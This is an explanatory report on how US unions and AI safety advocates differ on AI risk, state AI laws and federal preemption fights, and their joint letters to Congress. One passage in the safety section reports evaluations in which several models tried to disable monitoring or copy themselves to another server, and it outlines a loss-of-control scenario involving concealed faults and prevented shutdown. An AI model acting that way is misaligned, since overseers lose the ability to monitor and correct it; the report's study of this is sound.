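# US labor unions and AI safety advocates in the debate over AI policy

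## What unions and AI safety advocates mean by AI risk

American labor unions and AI safety advocates both want government to regulate artificial intelligence, but they worry about different dangers. Unions worry mainly about employers using AI to cut jobs, monitor staff and weaken the bargaining position of the workers who remain. AI safety advocates, among them the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Center for AI Safety, worry mainly about catastrophic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale, such as an attack with a biological weapon made with AI's help or an AI system that people can no longer control. Many of them are most concerned about existential risk, the part of catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future.

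The AFL-CIO is the main voice of organized labor. It is a federation of 65 unions representing 15 million workers, according to Fortune (2026), and its affiliated unions set their own policies. Liz Shuler, the federation's president, created its technology policy arm, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, in 2021. Lauren McFerran became the institute's executive director in February 2026, as Smith (2026) reported in *Former NLRB Chairman Joins AFL-CIO Tech Institute*. McFerran had chaired the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces most private-sector labor law. Choosing a former labor regulator to lead its AI policy fits the federation's view of AI as a labor issue.

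Collective bargaining is central to that view. A union negotiates a binding contract with an employer on behalf of a group of workers, covering pay, hours and working conditions. Few Americans have such a contract. The political scientist Hertel-Fernandez (2026) reports in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that union membership has fallen from roughly a third of the workforce in the 1950s to about one worker in ten. Unions therefore also seek legislation, and there both movements face federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In this debate, the term usually means a bar on some or all state AI laws.

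### The unions' account of harm

In the unions' account, AI risk begins when an employer buys software that assigns calls, sets schedules or scores performance. The software needs data, so the employer records more of what workers do, often without telling them. The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a statement of principles, cites systems that alert managers when people talk in a bathroom or use the word "union", and employers who punish workers for not smiling enough.

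The data gives employers control over workers. They can raise the pace of work, discipline people who fall behind, or feed the records into systems that take over part of the job. Workers who want to object have to consider whether they could lose their pay. *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, published by the Economic Policy Institute, a labor-aligned think tank, stresses how hard it is for workers to opt out of AI management or leave jobs with bad conditions.

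Two of the institute's economists think that last step matters far more than the others. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) blame slow wage growth on policy decisions that favored employers and argue that technology had little to do with it. If they are right, a scheduling program that is only a nuisance to workers with a strong contract would be a threat to workers without one.

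The available evidence does not establish how common these harms are. Tony Barlow, a local vice president of the Communications Workers of America, told a congressional field hearing that most workers felt AI tools had sped up work and expanded monitoring and discipline, according to NABET-CWA's *CWA Local Vice President Gives Powerful Testimony in Congressional AI Hearing*. His union is a party to the dispute. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy at Harvard Law School points to a growing number of formal complaints about such tools, but adds that researchers are still assessing the effects on autonomy, health and safety. Shuler has cited an AFL-CIO survey of more than 1,200 workers, reported in National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*, in which 95 percent opposed using AI for hiring, firing or setting pay and 94 percent wanted to know when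 AI monitors them. The survey is good evidence of what those workers want, but it does not measure how many have lost a job or a shift to an algorithm.

The AFL-CIO published its principles on October 15, 2025. There are eight:

1. **Labor rights.** Employers should negotiate over new technology, give advance notice of job cuts and keep AI out of union-busting.
2. **Guardrails at work.** Workers should know what data an employer collects and have to opt in. A human should review automated decisions, and workers should be able to appeal those on scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing.
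3. **Copyright and likeness.** AI companies should train on creative work only with explicit consent and payment.
4. **Training.** Union apprenticeships and joint labor-management programs should prepare workers for new skills.
5. **A voice in research.** Publicly funded AI research should include workers and unions from the start.
6. **Transparency and accountability.** Workers should get plain explanations and be free to override an AI decision on their professional judgment. AI companies and employers that cause harm should face significant penalties.
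7. **Government purchasing.** Public agencies should refuse unsafe systems and negotiate with their staff's unions before adopting new ones.
8. **Civil rights and democracy.** The law should bar discriminatory systems and punish the use of AI to undermine elections.

The AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026), which the federation's executive council submitted to the June convention in Minneapolis, keeps these eight headings and uses much angrier language about "Big Tech billionaires". It also adds a campaign with three objectives. Under "guardrails", the council wants worker-centered legislation in every state and a rule barring governments from letting technology decide people's rights or using it as an excuse to eliminate positions. Under "guarantees", it wants employers, government and technology companies to share responsibility for a stronger safety net. "Growth and opportunity" covers training,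 a share of the economic gains, and a duty on public and private employers to bargain over the development and deployment of AI.

Neither AFL-CIO text mentions catastrophic or existential risk, extinction, superintelligence, or any scenario in which an AI system escapes human control, though neither disputes that AI could cause a catastrophe. The nearest passage, in Resolution 7, calls unregulated AI a "clear and present danger" to safety, privacy and democracy. But the press release that the AFL-CIO issued with the principles quotes Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions: "Unregulated AI poses an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity." Gonzalez also accuses technology companies of pushing deregulation and of building systems that harm workers without accountability. She uses the vocabulary of existential risk without describing the mechanism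 that safety advocates have in mind.

The remedy that follows most directly from the unions' account is more bargaining power, and much of it has no AI in it. On November 30, 2026, the think tank and the Tech Institute, with two partner groups, published Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*. Its authors, Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders, argue that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs, and that union contracts have already won limits on surveillance and protections against displacement. They urge Congress to pass bills like the PRO Act. Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever* lists several of that bill's provisions:

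- a ban on meetings that employers force workers to attend to hear their views on unionizing
- stronger protection against retaliation for organizing
- civil penalties for companies and their officers
- new rules on how employers classify contractors and franchise workers

None of these four concerns AI. For the think tank and its partners, general labor law is AI policy.

The PRO Act leaves out sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate for a whole industry at once. According to the Economic Policy Institute, the main federal labor statute has long treated bargaining with one employer at one worksite as the default. That matters for AI because a contract won at one call center doesn't stop a competitor from installing the same software. In its earlier framework, the institute had two aims besides bargaining: removing AI-specific barriers to worker voice while strengthening employment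 protections, and making it easier for workers to find better jobs. Hertel-Fernandez would go further and let unions run unemployment insurance funds, so that workers displaced by AI would come into contact with a union when they needed help.

### The AI safety account of harm

On October 22, 2025, a week after the AFL-CIO released its principles, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it.

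For AI safety advocates, the chain of harm starts earlier, when a developer trains a model. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model scores well on its tasks, and engineers cannot tell from those settings what the model will do in a new situation. The company then connects the model to tools so that it can run code, use computers and act for hours with little supervision. Disaster could then happen in two main ways. A person may use the system to build a weapon or mount a cyberattack, or the system may pursue goals that its developers never intended. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, adds that either is more likely when competition pushes companies to release systems too soon, or when organizations are careless.

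The chain of events that safety advocates fear ends with people unable to correct an AI system's faults. A system more capable than its overseers could conceal those faults, copy itself to other machines or prevent a shutdown. In tests that the evaluation group Apollo Research published in December 2024, several leading models tried to disable monitoring or copy themselves to another server after they were given a strong goal that clashed with their overseers' plans. The tests are evidence for parts of this scenario, though the settings were contrived and the models had no real means of escape. The final step, in which nobody can take back control, is a forecast. Safety advocates argue that a society that waits to observe it will have no chance to respond.

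### Where the two accounts part

| | Unions | AI safety advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | Employers and public agencies that deploy AI, with AI companies behind them | Developers of the most capable models, people who misuse those models, and systems outside human control |
| Who suffers it | Workers first, then the people they serve | Potentially everyone, including people who never use AI |
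| Whom to regulate | Chiefly the deployer | Chiefly the developer |
| Remedy | Bargaining, notice, consent, human review, limits on surveillance, income support | Testing before release, security, incident reports, power to halt development |

The two groups' concerns overlap more than a table suggests. The AFL-CIO wants penalties for AI companies as well as employers, and its Resolution 7 claims a say for working people over "how and whether" AI is developed. Taken literally, "whether" would extend that say to decisions made in AI laboratories. On the AI safety side, the *Statement on Superintelligence* lists economic obsolescence first among its concerns, before extinction.

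The deeper disagreement is about whether AI resembles earlier machines. The AFL-CIO cites a century of negotiating over new technology in its principles and concludes that "AI is no different." There is precedent for this view. Hertel-Fernandez describes how the Congress of Industrial Organizations, which later merged into the AFL-CIO, faced the automation of assembly lines 75 years ago. Its leaders did not want to stop the machines, but they demanded power over how employers introduced them. Safety advocates think the comparison fails for the most capable systems because, unlike assembly lines, these systems can make plans. Bargaining with an employer over a machine assumes that the employer controls it, which may not be true of such systems.

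Both movements say they want "AI safety", but they mean different things by it. In its 2025 press release, the AFL-CIO promised to fight for "strong AI safety policy" in the states and spoke of "worker-centered AI safety", by which it meant protection from surveillance, unsafe quotas and careless automation. The Center for AI Safety uses the term to mean preventing catastrophe. Polling does little to separate the two meanings. The AFL-CIO cites a figure that some 80 percent of Americans want strong government rules for "AI safety and data security", a phrase that could cover both a nurse's worry about tracking and a researcher's worry about bioweapons. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), a letter about employers' use of AI, likewise claims bipartisan support for "AI safety measures". Its signers include the Future of Life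 Institute and Encode.

### An illustration: an AI agent on a hospital ward

Suppose a hospital adopts an AI agent, software that carries out a series of actions on its own, to schedule nurses and direct them during shifts. The hospital buys the agent from a vendor, which built it on a large model licensed from a leading AI developer. On one ward, six nurses care for five patients each. The agent predicts a quiet night and cuts the shift to five nurses, so each now has six patients. It tracks their badges, sends them from room to room and reports slow responses to a manager. At two in the morning, it directs a nurse to leave a patient who the nurse believes is getting worse.

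A union would inspect the ward and ask what the badges record, who sees the data, whether a slow response can lead to discipline, and who approved the cut from six nurses to five. Under the AFL-CIO's principles, the hospital should have negotiated before switching the agent on, and it should not punish the nurse for staying with the patient. The union would also want a way to appeal the manager's report and protection for any nurse who tells a regulator that the predictions are wrong. Nearly all of these duties fall on the hospital.

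An AI safety advocate would first ask the company that trained the underlying model whether it tested if the model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. The advocate would also ask whether the model behaves the same way when it detects a test, and whether a thief could copy it. At the hospital, the advocate would check what the agent has permission to do, whether staff can shut it off, and whether anyone keeps a log of its actions. The advocate would want serious failures reported to the developer and a public authority, because the same model may be running in thousands of other places.

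Addressing unions' concerns about AI can leave safety advocates' concerns unresolved, and vice versa. A hospital can use a model that passes every test for dangerous capabilities to run a ward with too few nurses. A union contract can protect every nurse in that hospital without affecting what the developer trains next year. The two groups' concerns overlap when a nurse overrides an AI agent. Unions defend the override as professional judgment and safety advocates defend it as human control, and both would want a record of it.

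### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics on the left consider the safety advocates' account harmful as well as incomplete. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product but presents them as threats instead of promises. Critics who apply the idea to AI argue that a warning that a chatbot's successors might end humanity also advertises their power, which impresses investors and makes the companies look like the only people able to manage the danger. Meanwhile, they say, legislators spend their time on a hypothetical disaster while employers continue to track workers with electronic badges. Critics found support for this view in May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk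 of extinction. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors had made a similar case that March against an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that its focus on hypothetical risks ignored existing harms, including the exploitation of workers.

Leigh Phillips, a socialist science writer, answered the critics from within the left in a September 2026 *Jacobin* article titled "AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk." He accepts that companies hype AI but disagrees that this makes the risk unreal. His logic is sound, because a company's motive for making a claim does not settle whether the claim is true. An arms manufacturer has a reason to boast about the range of its missiles, but the missiles still endanger people within that range. The suspicion of exaggeration has also become less convincing as AI systems have improved. Hertel-Fernandez, arguing for stronger unions in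 October 2026, begins by acknowledging that AI is advancing in "remarkable and unprecedented ways".

Labor can also be accused of criti-hype. When the AFL-CIO launched its principles, it warned of the mass job losses that many AI leaders have themselves predicted, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). If repeating the industry's forecasts discredits an argument about extinction, it should discredit one about layoffs too. Bivens and Zipperer come close to accepting this. They argue that talk of AI too often distracts from the imbalance of power between employers and workers. The AFL-CIO's Resolution 7 describes AI as both "often fundamentally flawed" and a threat to jobs. These claims are compatible, since an employer can replace a good worker with a bad system.

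Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction reduce concern about AI's other risks. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, headlines about its immediate effects on society, or headlines about its benefits, and then reported how much various risks concerned them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, reports that people worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones, and that the catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms.

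This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that people have a fixed capacity for worry and direct it at whatever sounds worst. The critics' more serious complaint is about institutions, because legislatures have limited hearing days and foundations have limited money. Hoes and Gilardi measured individual attitudes, so their results leave that complaint open. Testing it would require comparing the hearings, bills and grants that went to workplace AI before and after extinction warnings became prominent in 2023.

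## State AI laws and the attempts to override them

State legislatures have addressed the concerns of both labor unions and AI safety advocates. Several have passed workplace AI laws, which limit how employers may use AI to monitor, manage, discipline or replace workers. California, New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, which put safety duties on the developers of the most capable models. Since the spring of 2025, the White House and some members of Congress have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws.

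### Workplace AI laws

On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed five union-sponsored bills on AI at work. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored four of them, three jointly with the Teamsters, and the California Nurses Association sponsored the fifth. In the federation's summary:

- SB 947 bars employers from using AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight and corroborating data.
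- SB 951 gives workers more information about layoffs that AI causes and directs the state's employment department to study AI's effect on hiring.
- AB 1331 bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms.
- AB 1883 bans AI surveillance that infers or predicts workers' emotional states or collects their neural data.
- AB 1979 keeps clinical decisions in the hands of licensed health professionals.

Earlier that month Newsom had signed SB 928, which bars the California State University from replacing its faculty with AI, and AB 1609, which requires businesses to provide a human customer service agent within 15 minutes of a request. In the hospital example described earlier, SB 947 would protect the nurse who stays with a failing patient, because the hospital could not discipline the nurse based solely on the AI agent's report. But the federation's summary mentions no requirement that the hospital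 negotiate before installing the agent, which is the first demand in the AFL-CIO's principles.

The signing reversed a defeat from 2025, when the legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", and Newsom vetoed it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces*, the bill would have stopped employers from relying primarily on software to fire or discipline people, and would have outlawed tools that predict workers' behavior, emotions or personality. Newsom objected that its notice requirements reached even harmless tools and that its restrictions were too broad. The unions came back with narrower bills, including SB 947 on discipline and firing and AB 1883 on tools that predict emotions. They also made a second veto politically riskier. At a 2026 press conference in Sacramento, described in AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call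 on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*, Shuler and the leaders of five state federations warned that any candidate who wanted labor's support would have to back limits on AI.

Employers and technology companies lobbied against the bills and, according to Shuler, spent millions of dollars doing so. Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a tech industry group, had made the economic argument against limiting AI in a 2025 emailed statement to The Washington Post. He said that progress often comes from technologies that replace workers, as it did when elevator operators disappeared, and that limiting AI would slow wage growth. He wanted unions to press Congress for better help for displaced workers instead. His argument applies better to a law that bars a university from replacing its faculty with AI than to one that requires a person to review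 firings, because the second still lets employers automate jobs.

Atkinson's objection applies most directly to the Teamsters' bills on driverless vehicles. In Massachusetts, the union has backed a bill that would require every autonomous vehicle to carry a human safety operator who can intervene during the ride, which would rule out driverless taxis. Tom Mari, president of Teamsters Local 25, has accused the robotaxi company Waymo of trying to make trillions of dollars by eliminating jobs, though the union also argues that the vehicles endanger the public. In California, Newsom vetoed Teamsters-backed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required human operators in heavy autonomous trucks.

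Unions want to carry such laws to other states. In the summer of 2025 the AFL-CIO set up a task force, co-chaired by Gonzalez, to write model bills. "We cannot allow AI and technology to be our next NAFTA," she said, citing the 1990s trade agreement that many unions blame for lost factory jobs. Connecticut has since passed SB 5, which requires employers to tell the state whether a mass layoff is related to AI.

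### Frontier AI laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their text. They cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, responds to the risks it finds and protects its models from theft. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The three measures differ in their details, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* sets out most of the differences.

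| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Notable addition | Whistleblower protection, with an anonymous internal channel | Ownership filings with the state | Independent audits, ownership filings and whistleblower protection |

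None of the three laws prohibits a company from releasing a dangerous model. They rely on publicity, and a company can comply while revealing little. Charlie Bullock, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", gives the example in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) of Elon Musk's company xAI, which meets California's requirement with a bare-bones document in general terms. He also expects auditors in Illinois to compete by being undemanding, because developers choose and pay their own auditors and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them.

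Unions have shown some interest in this kind of law. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, supported SB 1047, a stricter California bill on frontier developers that Newsom vetoed in 2024. In June 2026 the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the Communications Workers of America, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and AFSCME, which represents public employees, signed Demand Progress' letter to Congress, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The letter defends the states' existing AI laws and calls transparency from the largest developers "worth doing". It adds that transparency and audit rules of this sort would not make any company build a safe product, and some safety advocates would agree.

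### Four federal attempts, May 2025 to March 2026

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to the budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have stopped states from enforcing nearly any law that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, including workplace and frontier AI laws. It spared laws that made AI easier to deploy, and a late change also exempted state rules that carried criminal penalties. Jody Calemine, the AFL-CIO's director of government affairs, replied in the federation's *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI* that a state would then have to criminalize anything it wanted to regulate, and that workers would have no rights of their own to enforce.

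Calemine's letter listed harms by occupation, from nurses whose patient assignments come from secret algorithms to warehouse workers under surveillance in bathrooms. Calemine also wrote of AI systems that "it is difficult to predict what they will be capable of" next year, let alone over ten years. AI safety advocates similarly argue that because nobody can forecast the next model's abilities, government should keep the power to act before it knows exactly what it will face. However, the AFL-CIO was defending the right of states to respond to new harms as they appear, while safety advocates want developers to test for them before release. Calemine's argument is also hard to reconcile with the federation's later claim that AI is no different from earlier technology.

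On June 18, 2025, AFL-CIO (2025) repeated the argument to the Senate in a letter with 32 other unions and union bodies, including the SEIU, the autoworkers' and football players' unions, and several building trades unions. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then offered a compromise that cut the ban to five years. Calemine (2025) called it "dangerously worse" than the original because it would also have blocked common-law claims, such as suits for negligence or fraud, that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The federation asked senators to strike the whole provision, which they did on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

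The push for federal preemption resumed in the autumn. President Trump declared in November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026), and technology companies pressed Congress to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. In a November 20 letter to the House, Shuler opposed any provision that would ban or curtail state guardrails and called it outrageous to reopen the question months after such a lopsided vote (AFL-CIO, 2025). She argued that states had to keep the authority to make their own rules because the federal government had failed to make any. Congress left preemption out of the defense bill text it released on December 7.

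Four days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal a state law. The order instead told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), both xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a law against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado rewrote the act in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The suits may have hastened the change, though Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law in 2025.

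The White House followed the order on March 20, 2026, with a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework would have kept states from enforcing AI restrictions related to safety and discrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Technology companies and venture capitalists praised it, and lawmakers in states with strict AI laws objected. It had no legal force without an act of Congress. Shuler's November complaint is relevant to both the order and the framework, since neither set binding rules for employers to replace the state laws it targeted.

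### What the June 2026 draft would have suspended

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan said she joined because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April. Unlike the earlier proposals, the draft offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists duties for large frontier developers similar to those in SB 53, plus federally licensed auditors and fines of up to $1 million a day.

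Section 121 would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment: setting training objectives, training and modifying the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The section would not have blocked laws of general applicability, common-law remedies, or rules on the use or deployment of AI.

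| State law | What it regulates | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 947 | Employers' use of AI to discipline and fire | Stays in force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers' safety work, mostly before release | Suspended for three years, with similar federal duties in its place |
| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Discrimination by AI systems, with duties on both developers and deployers | Deployers' duties stay; developers' duties are open to challenge |

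SB 947 is the clearest example of a state law that Section 121 would not have overridden, because it regulates an employer's use of a finished product. Newsom signed it after the draft came out, but that would not have exempted it, since Section 121 would have applied to later laws too.

SB 53 is nearly as clear a case. A state might argue that incident reports concern a model already in use, but the sponsors listed the frontier laws of all three states among those the draft would "federalize". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. According to the sponsors, the draft would also have overridden California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a state law on watermarking AI content.

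Colorado's law is harder to classify. Its 2024 version regulated use by requiring employers, lenders and other deployers to assess their systems for discrimination. It also required developers to take reasonable care against discrimination, and much of that care takes place during training. A court would have to decide whether such a duty "specifically" regulates development. Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase, so judges would have no firm precedent to follow. An ordinary civil rights law that bans discrimination by any method would survive preemption as a law of general applicability.

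### The case for one national rule

Obernolte and Trahan argued that developers build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," they wrote in an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Other supporters say consistent national standards help innovation and spare companies the cost of a growing patchwork of state laws, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

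The patchwork argument is weak for frontier laws, because the three states copied most of their requirements from one another. A developer that reports every serious incident within 24 hours meets all three deadlines. Bullock's argument about capacity is better. The Commerce Department can write detailed technical rules, license auditors and revoke their licenses, and no state agency has comparable staff or experience. If AI becomes a serious national security problem within a few years, the federal government will need that expertise already in place. This is a strong reason for a federal law, but Congress could pass one without suspending state laws, by setting a minimum and letting states go further.

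### Why unions and safety groups both opposed the draft

On its face, the draft left the unions' workplace laws alone, but several large unions immediately rejected it. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, Randi Weingarten of the AFT and Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union responded, "Hard no." They called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense that put the corporate agenda over workers' rights. That criticism overstates the effect of Section 121, which would have left a law like SB 947 in place.

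The June letter that the AFT also signed makes a more careful argument, which is that the line between development and deployment breaks down in practice. If a state forbids an algorithm to deny loans on the basis of race, the developer may have to retrain the model to comply, and can then claim that the state is regulating development. The word "specifically" gives states a good reply, but they would have to make it in court. The signers expect attorneys general with small budgets to avoid years of litigation against some of the richest companies in the world. If so, the draft could weaken a workplace law without suspending it.

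Unions would also have received little in return. The draft would have required employers to say in mass layoff notices when AI was a substantial factor and to estimate its share of the job losses. It also provided for better labor statistics, forecasts for at least 15 occupations and a study of aid for displaced workers. The sponsors' summary does not mention electronic monitoring, automated discipline or collective bargaining. In the letter that the Economic Policy Institute published that spring, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and its allies had asked Congress to put workers at the center of federal AI legislation.

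Safety groups had more to gain from the draft, but some still opposed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." Bullock's analysis identifies several gaps in the draft's protections. A developer would have had to hire an auditor and open its records, but might not have had to fix what the auditor found. Employees who warned the government about a serious danger would have been protected only if they were reporting a violation of federal law. The developers' new duties would have expired after three years. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because its preemption was so broad.

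Unions and safety advocates would want different changes to the bill. Bullock thinks most of the safety community would support it or stay neutral if it clearly overrode only the three frontier laws, because federal audits would be worth more than the state rules they replaced. That change would also remove much of the unions' legal worry, but it would give them nothing they had asked for on employers' conduct.

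### Where preemption stands in December 2026

No federal statute overrides state AI laws. The task force created by the 2025 order still threatens them. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of their draft into a bill, which they introduced on July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply its closest scrutiny to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Its preemption is much narrower than the June draft's. Broadband Breakfast reports that states could not put new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or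 incident reporting. Rules for deployers and users would remain in force, which protects workplace laws more clearly than the June draft did.

Trahan went further on November 19 and proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal act would survive. In the letter they signed in June, the unions had demanded a federal floor that states can build on. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January, when Democrats take control of the House, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They would also have to settle who decides which law is more protective. A 72-hour deadline for incident reports is clearly stricter than a 15-day one, but it is harder to rank an Illinois audit by a firm the developer chose against a federal assessment by a licensed firm.

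## Joint campaigns with AI safety and civil-rights groups

In September 2023, union leaders, the heads of the largest AI companies and academic researchers met behind closed doors at the Senate's first AI Insight Forum. AFT president Randi Weingarten left concerned about displaced workers and about "democracy and humankind", according to the union's statement that day.

Since December 2025, unions have signed four letters to Congress and one declaration, all involving AI safety groups. Unions that endorsed the declaration said that government should prohibit superintelligence, whereas those that signed a letter against a bill committed to little more than opposing that bill.

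### Letters against federal preemption

On December 3, 2025, the AFT, the Transport Workers Union and Working Partnerships USA, a California workers' advocacy group, asked congressional leaders to keep preemption out of the defense bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), which campaigns for safety rules on advanced AI, published their letter, but it contains nothing on catastrophic risk. Its examples are longshore workers who lost their jobs to port automation, software that fires people or manipulates their pay, and driverless vehicles on the road without proper oversight.

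Neither ARI nor any other safety or civil-rights group signed the letter, which names no organizer. ARI published it, which suggests that ARI helped to arrange it. ARI had a reason to help, since preemption threatened frontier AI laws as well as workplace ones, and some members of Congress will listen to teachers and transit workers sooner than to an AI safety group.

By the following spring, safety groups and a union had signed a joint letter. Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published the May 21 letter to Representative Trahan and is listed first among its signers. Nearly 50 organizations urged her to walk away from her talks with Representative Obernolte, describing themselves as a coalition that had spent a year fighting preemption. They included the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the AFT, which was the only major union to sign.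 Most of the other signers work on child safety or sexual exploitation, and the letter is mainly about deepfake pornography, social media and chatbots. It mentions workers once, in a list of people who were depending on Trahan. She and Obernolte released the draft two weeks later.

Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, published the letter against that draft on June 18. More than 100 organizations signed it, including five sizable unions and Demand Progress's lobbying arm, but this letter names no organizer either. The signers used a catastrophic risk to illustrate their objection to the line between development and deployment. They argued that a company could challenge a state law forbidding AI models to help build biological weapons by calling it a rule on development. As evidence, they cited the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which treat filters added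 after training as a weak last defense. Later in the letter, they discussed biased hiring and medical care.

The AFT, AFSCME, the Communications Workers, the SEIU and the Writers Guild of America West have signed a letter that includes a warning about AI and biological weapons. They signed it to defend states' power to act, and it doesn't commit them to any particular rule on such weapons.

The Future of Life Institute, Encode and ARI did not sign the June letter, though the first two had told Trahan in May to reject any deal that preempted state laws. Her draft came out between the two letters and included federal duties for frontier developers that safety groups had long wanted, which may have made some of them more willing to negotiate. But they may have had other reasons for not signing, and another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, did sign. The AFL-CIO signed none of the three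 letters and fought preemption in its own name. The AFT said its "hard no" to the draft echoed the AFL-CIO's statement.

### A letter about workers

The AFL-CIO signed a letter to Congress with AI safety groups in April 2026. Its Tech Institute led the effort with the Economic Policy Institute and two partner groups, We Build Progress and Workshop. Forty organizations signed at first, and the Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America added their names after the letter had been sent.

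The letter is about employers using AI in ways that violate workers' privacy, discriminate, and unsettle the finances of working families. Its signers praised bills on workplace surveillance, civil rights and labor statistics, and asked a new House Democratic commission on AI to follow the members who know labor law best. They wanted federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", because a rigid framework would soon be out of date. Safety advocates can accept that reasoning even if they don't care about scheduling software. Still, ARI, Encode and the Future of Life Institute endorsed a labor program although the letter did not mention catastrophic risk.

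| Letter | Unions | AI safety groups | Civil-rights groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, ARI | AFT, Transport Workers | None (ARI published it) | None |
| April 2026, Economic Policy Institute | AFL-CIO, AFT, AFSCME, Communications Workers, SEIU, United Food and Commercial Workers, Writers Guild West | ARI, Encode, Future of Life Institute | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, National Action Network, National Women's Law Center |
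| May 2026, Tech Oversight | AFT | Encode, Future of Life Institute | American Association of People with Disabilities, Equal Rights Advocates |
| June 2026, Demand Progress | AFT, AFSCME, Communications Workers, SEIU, Writers Guild West | Alliance for Secure AI | UnidosUS, National Action Network, National Women's Law Center |

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

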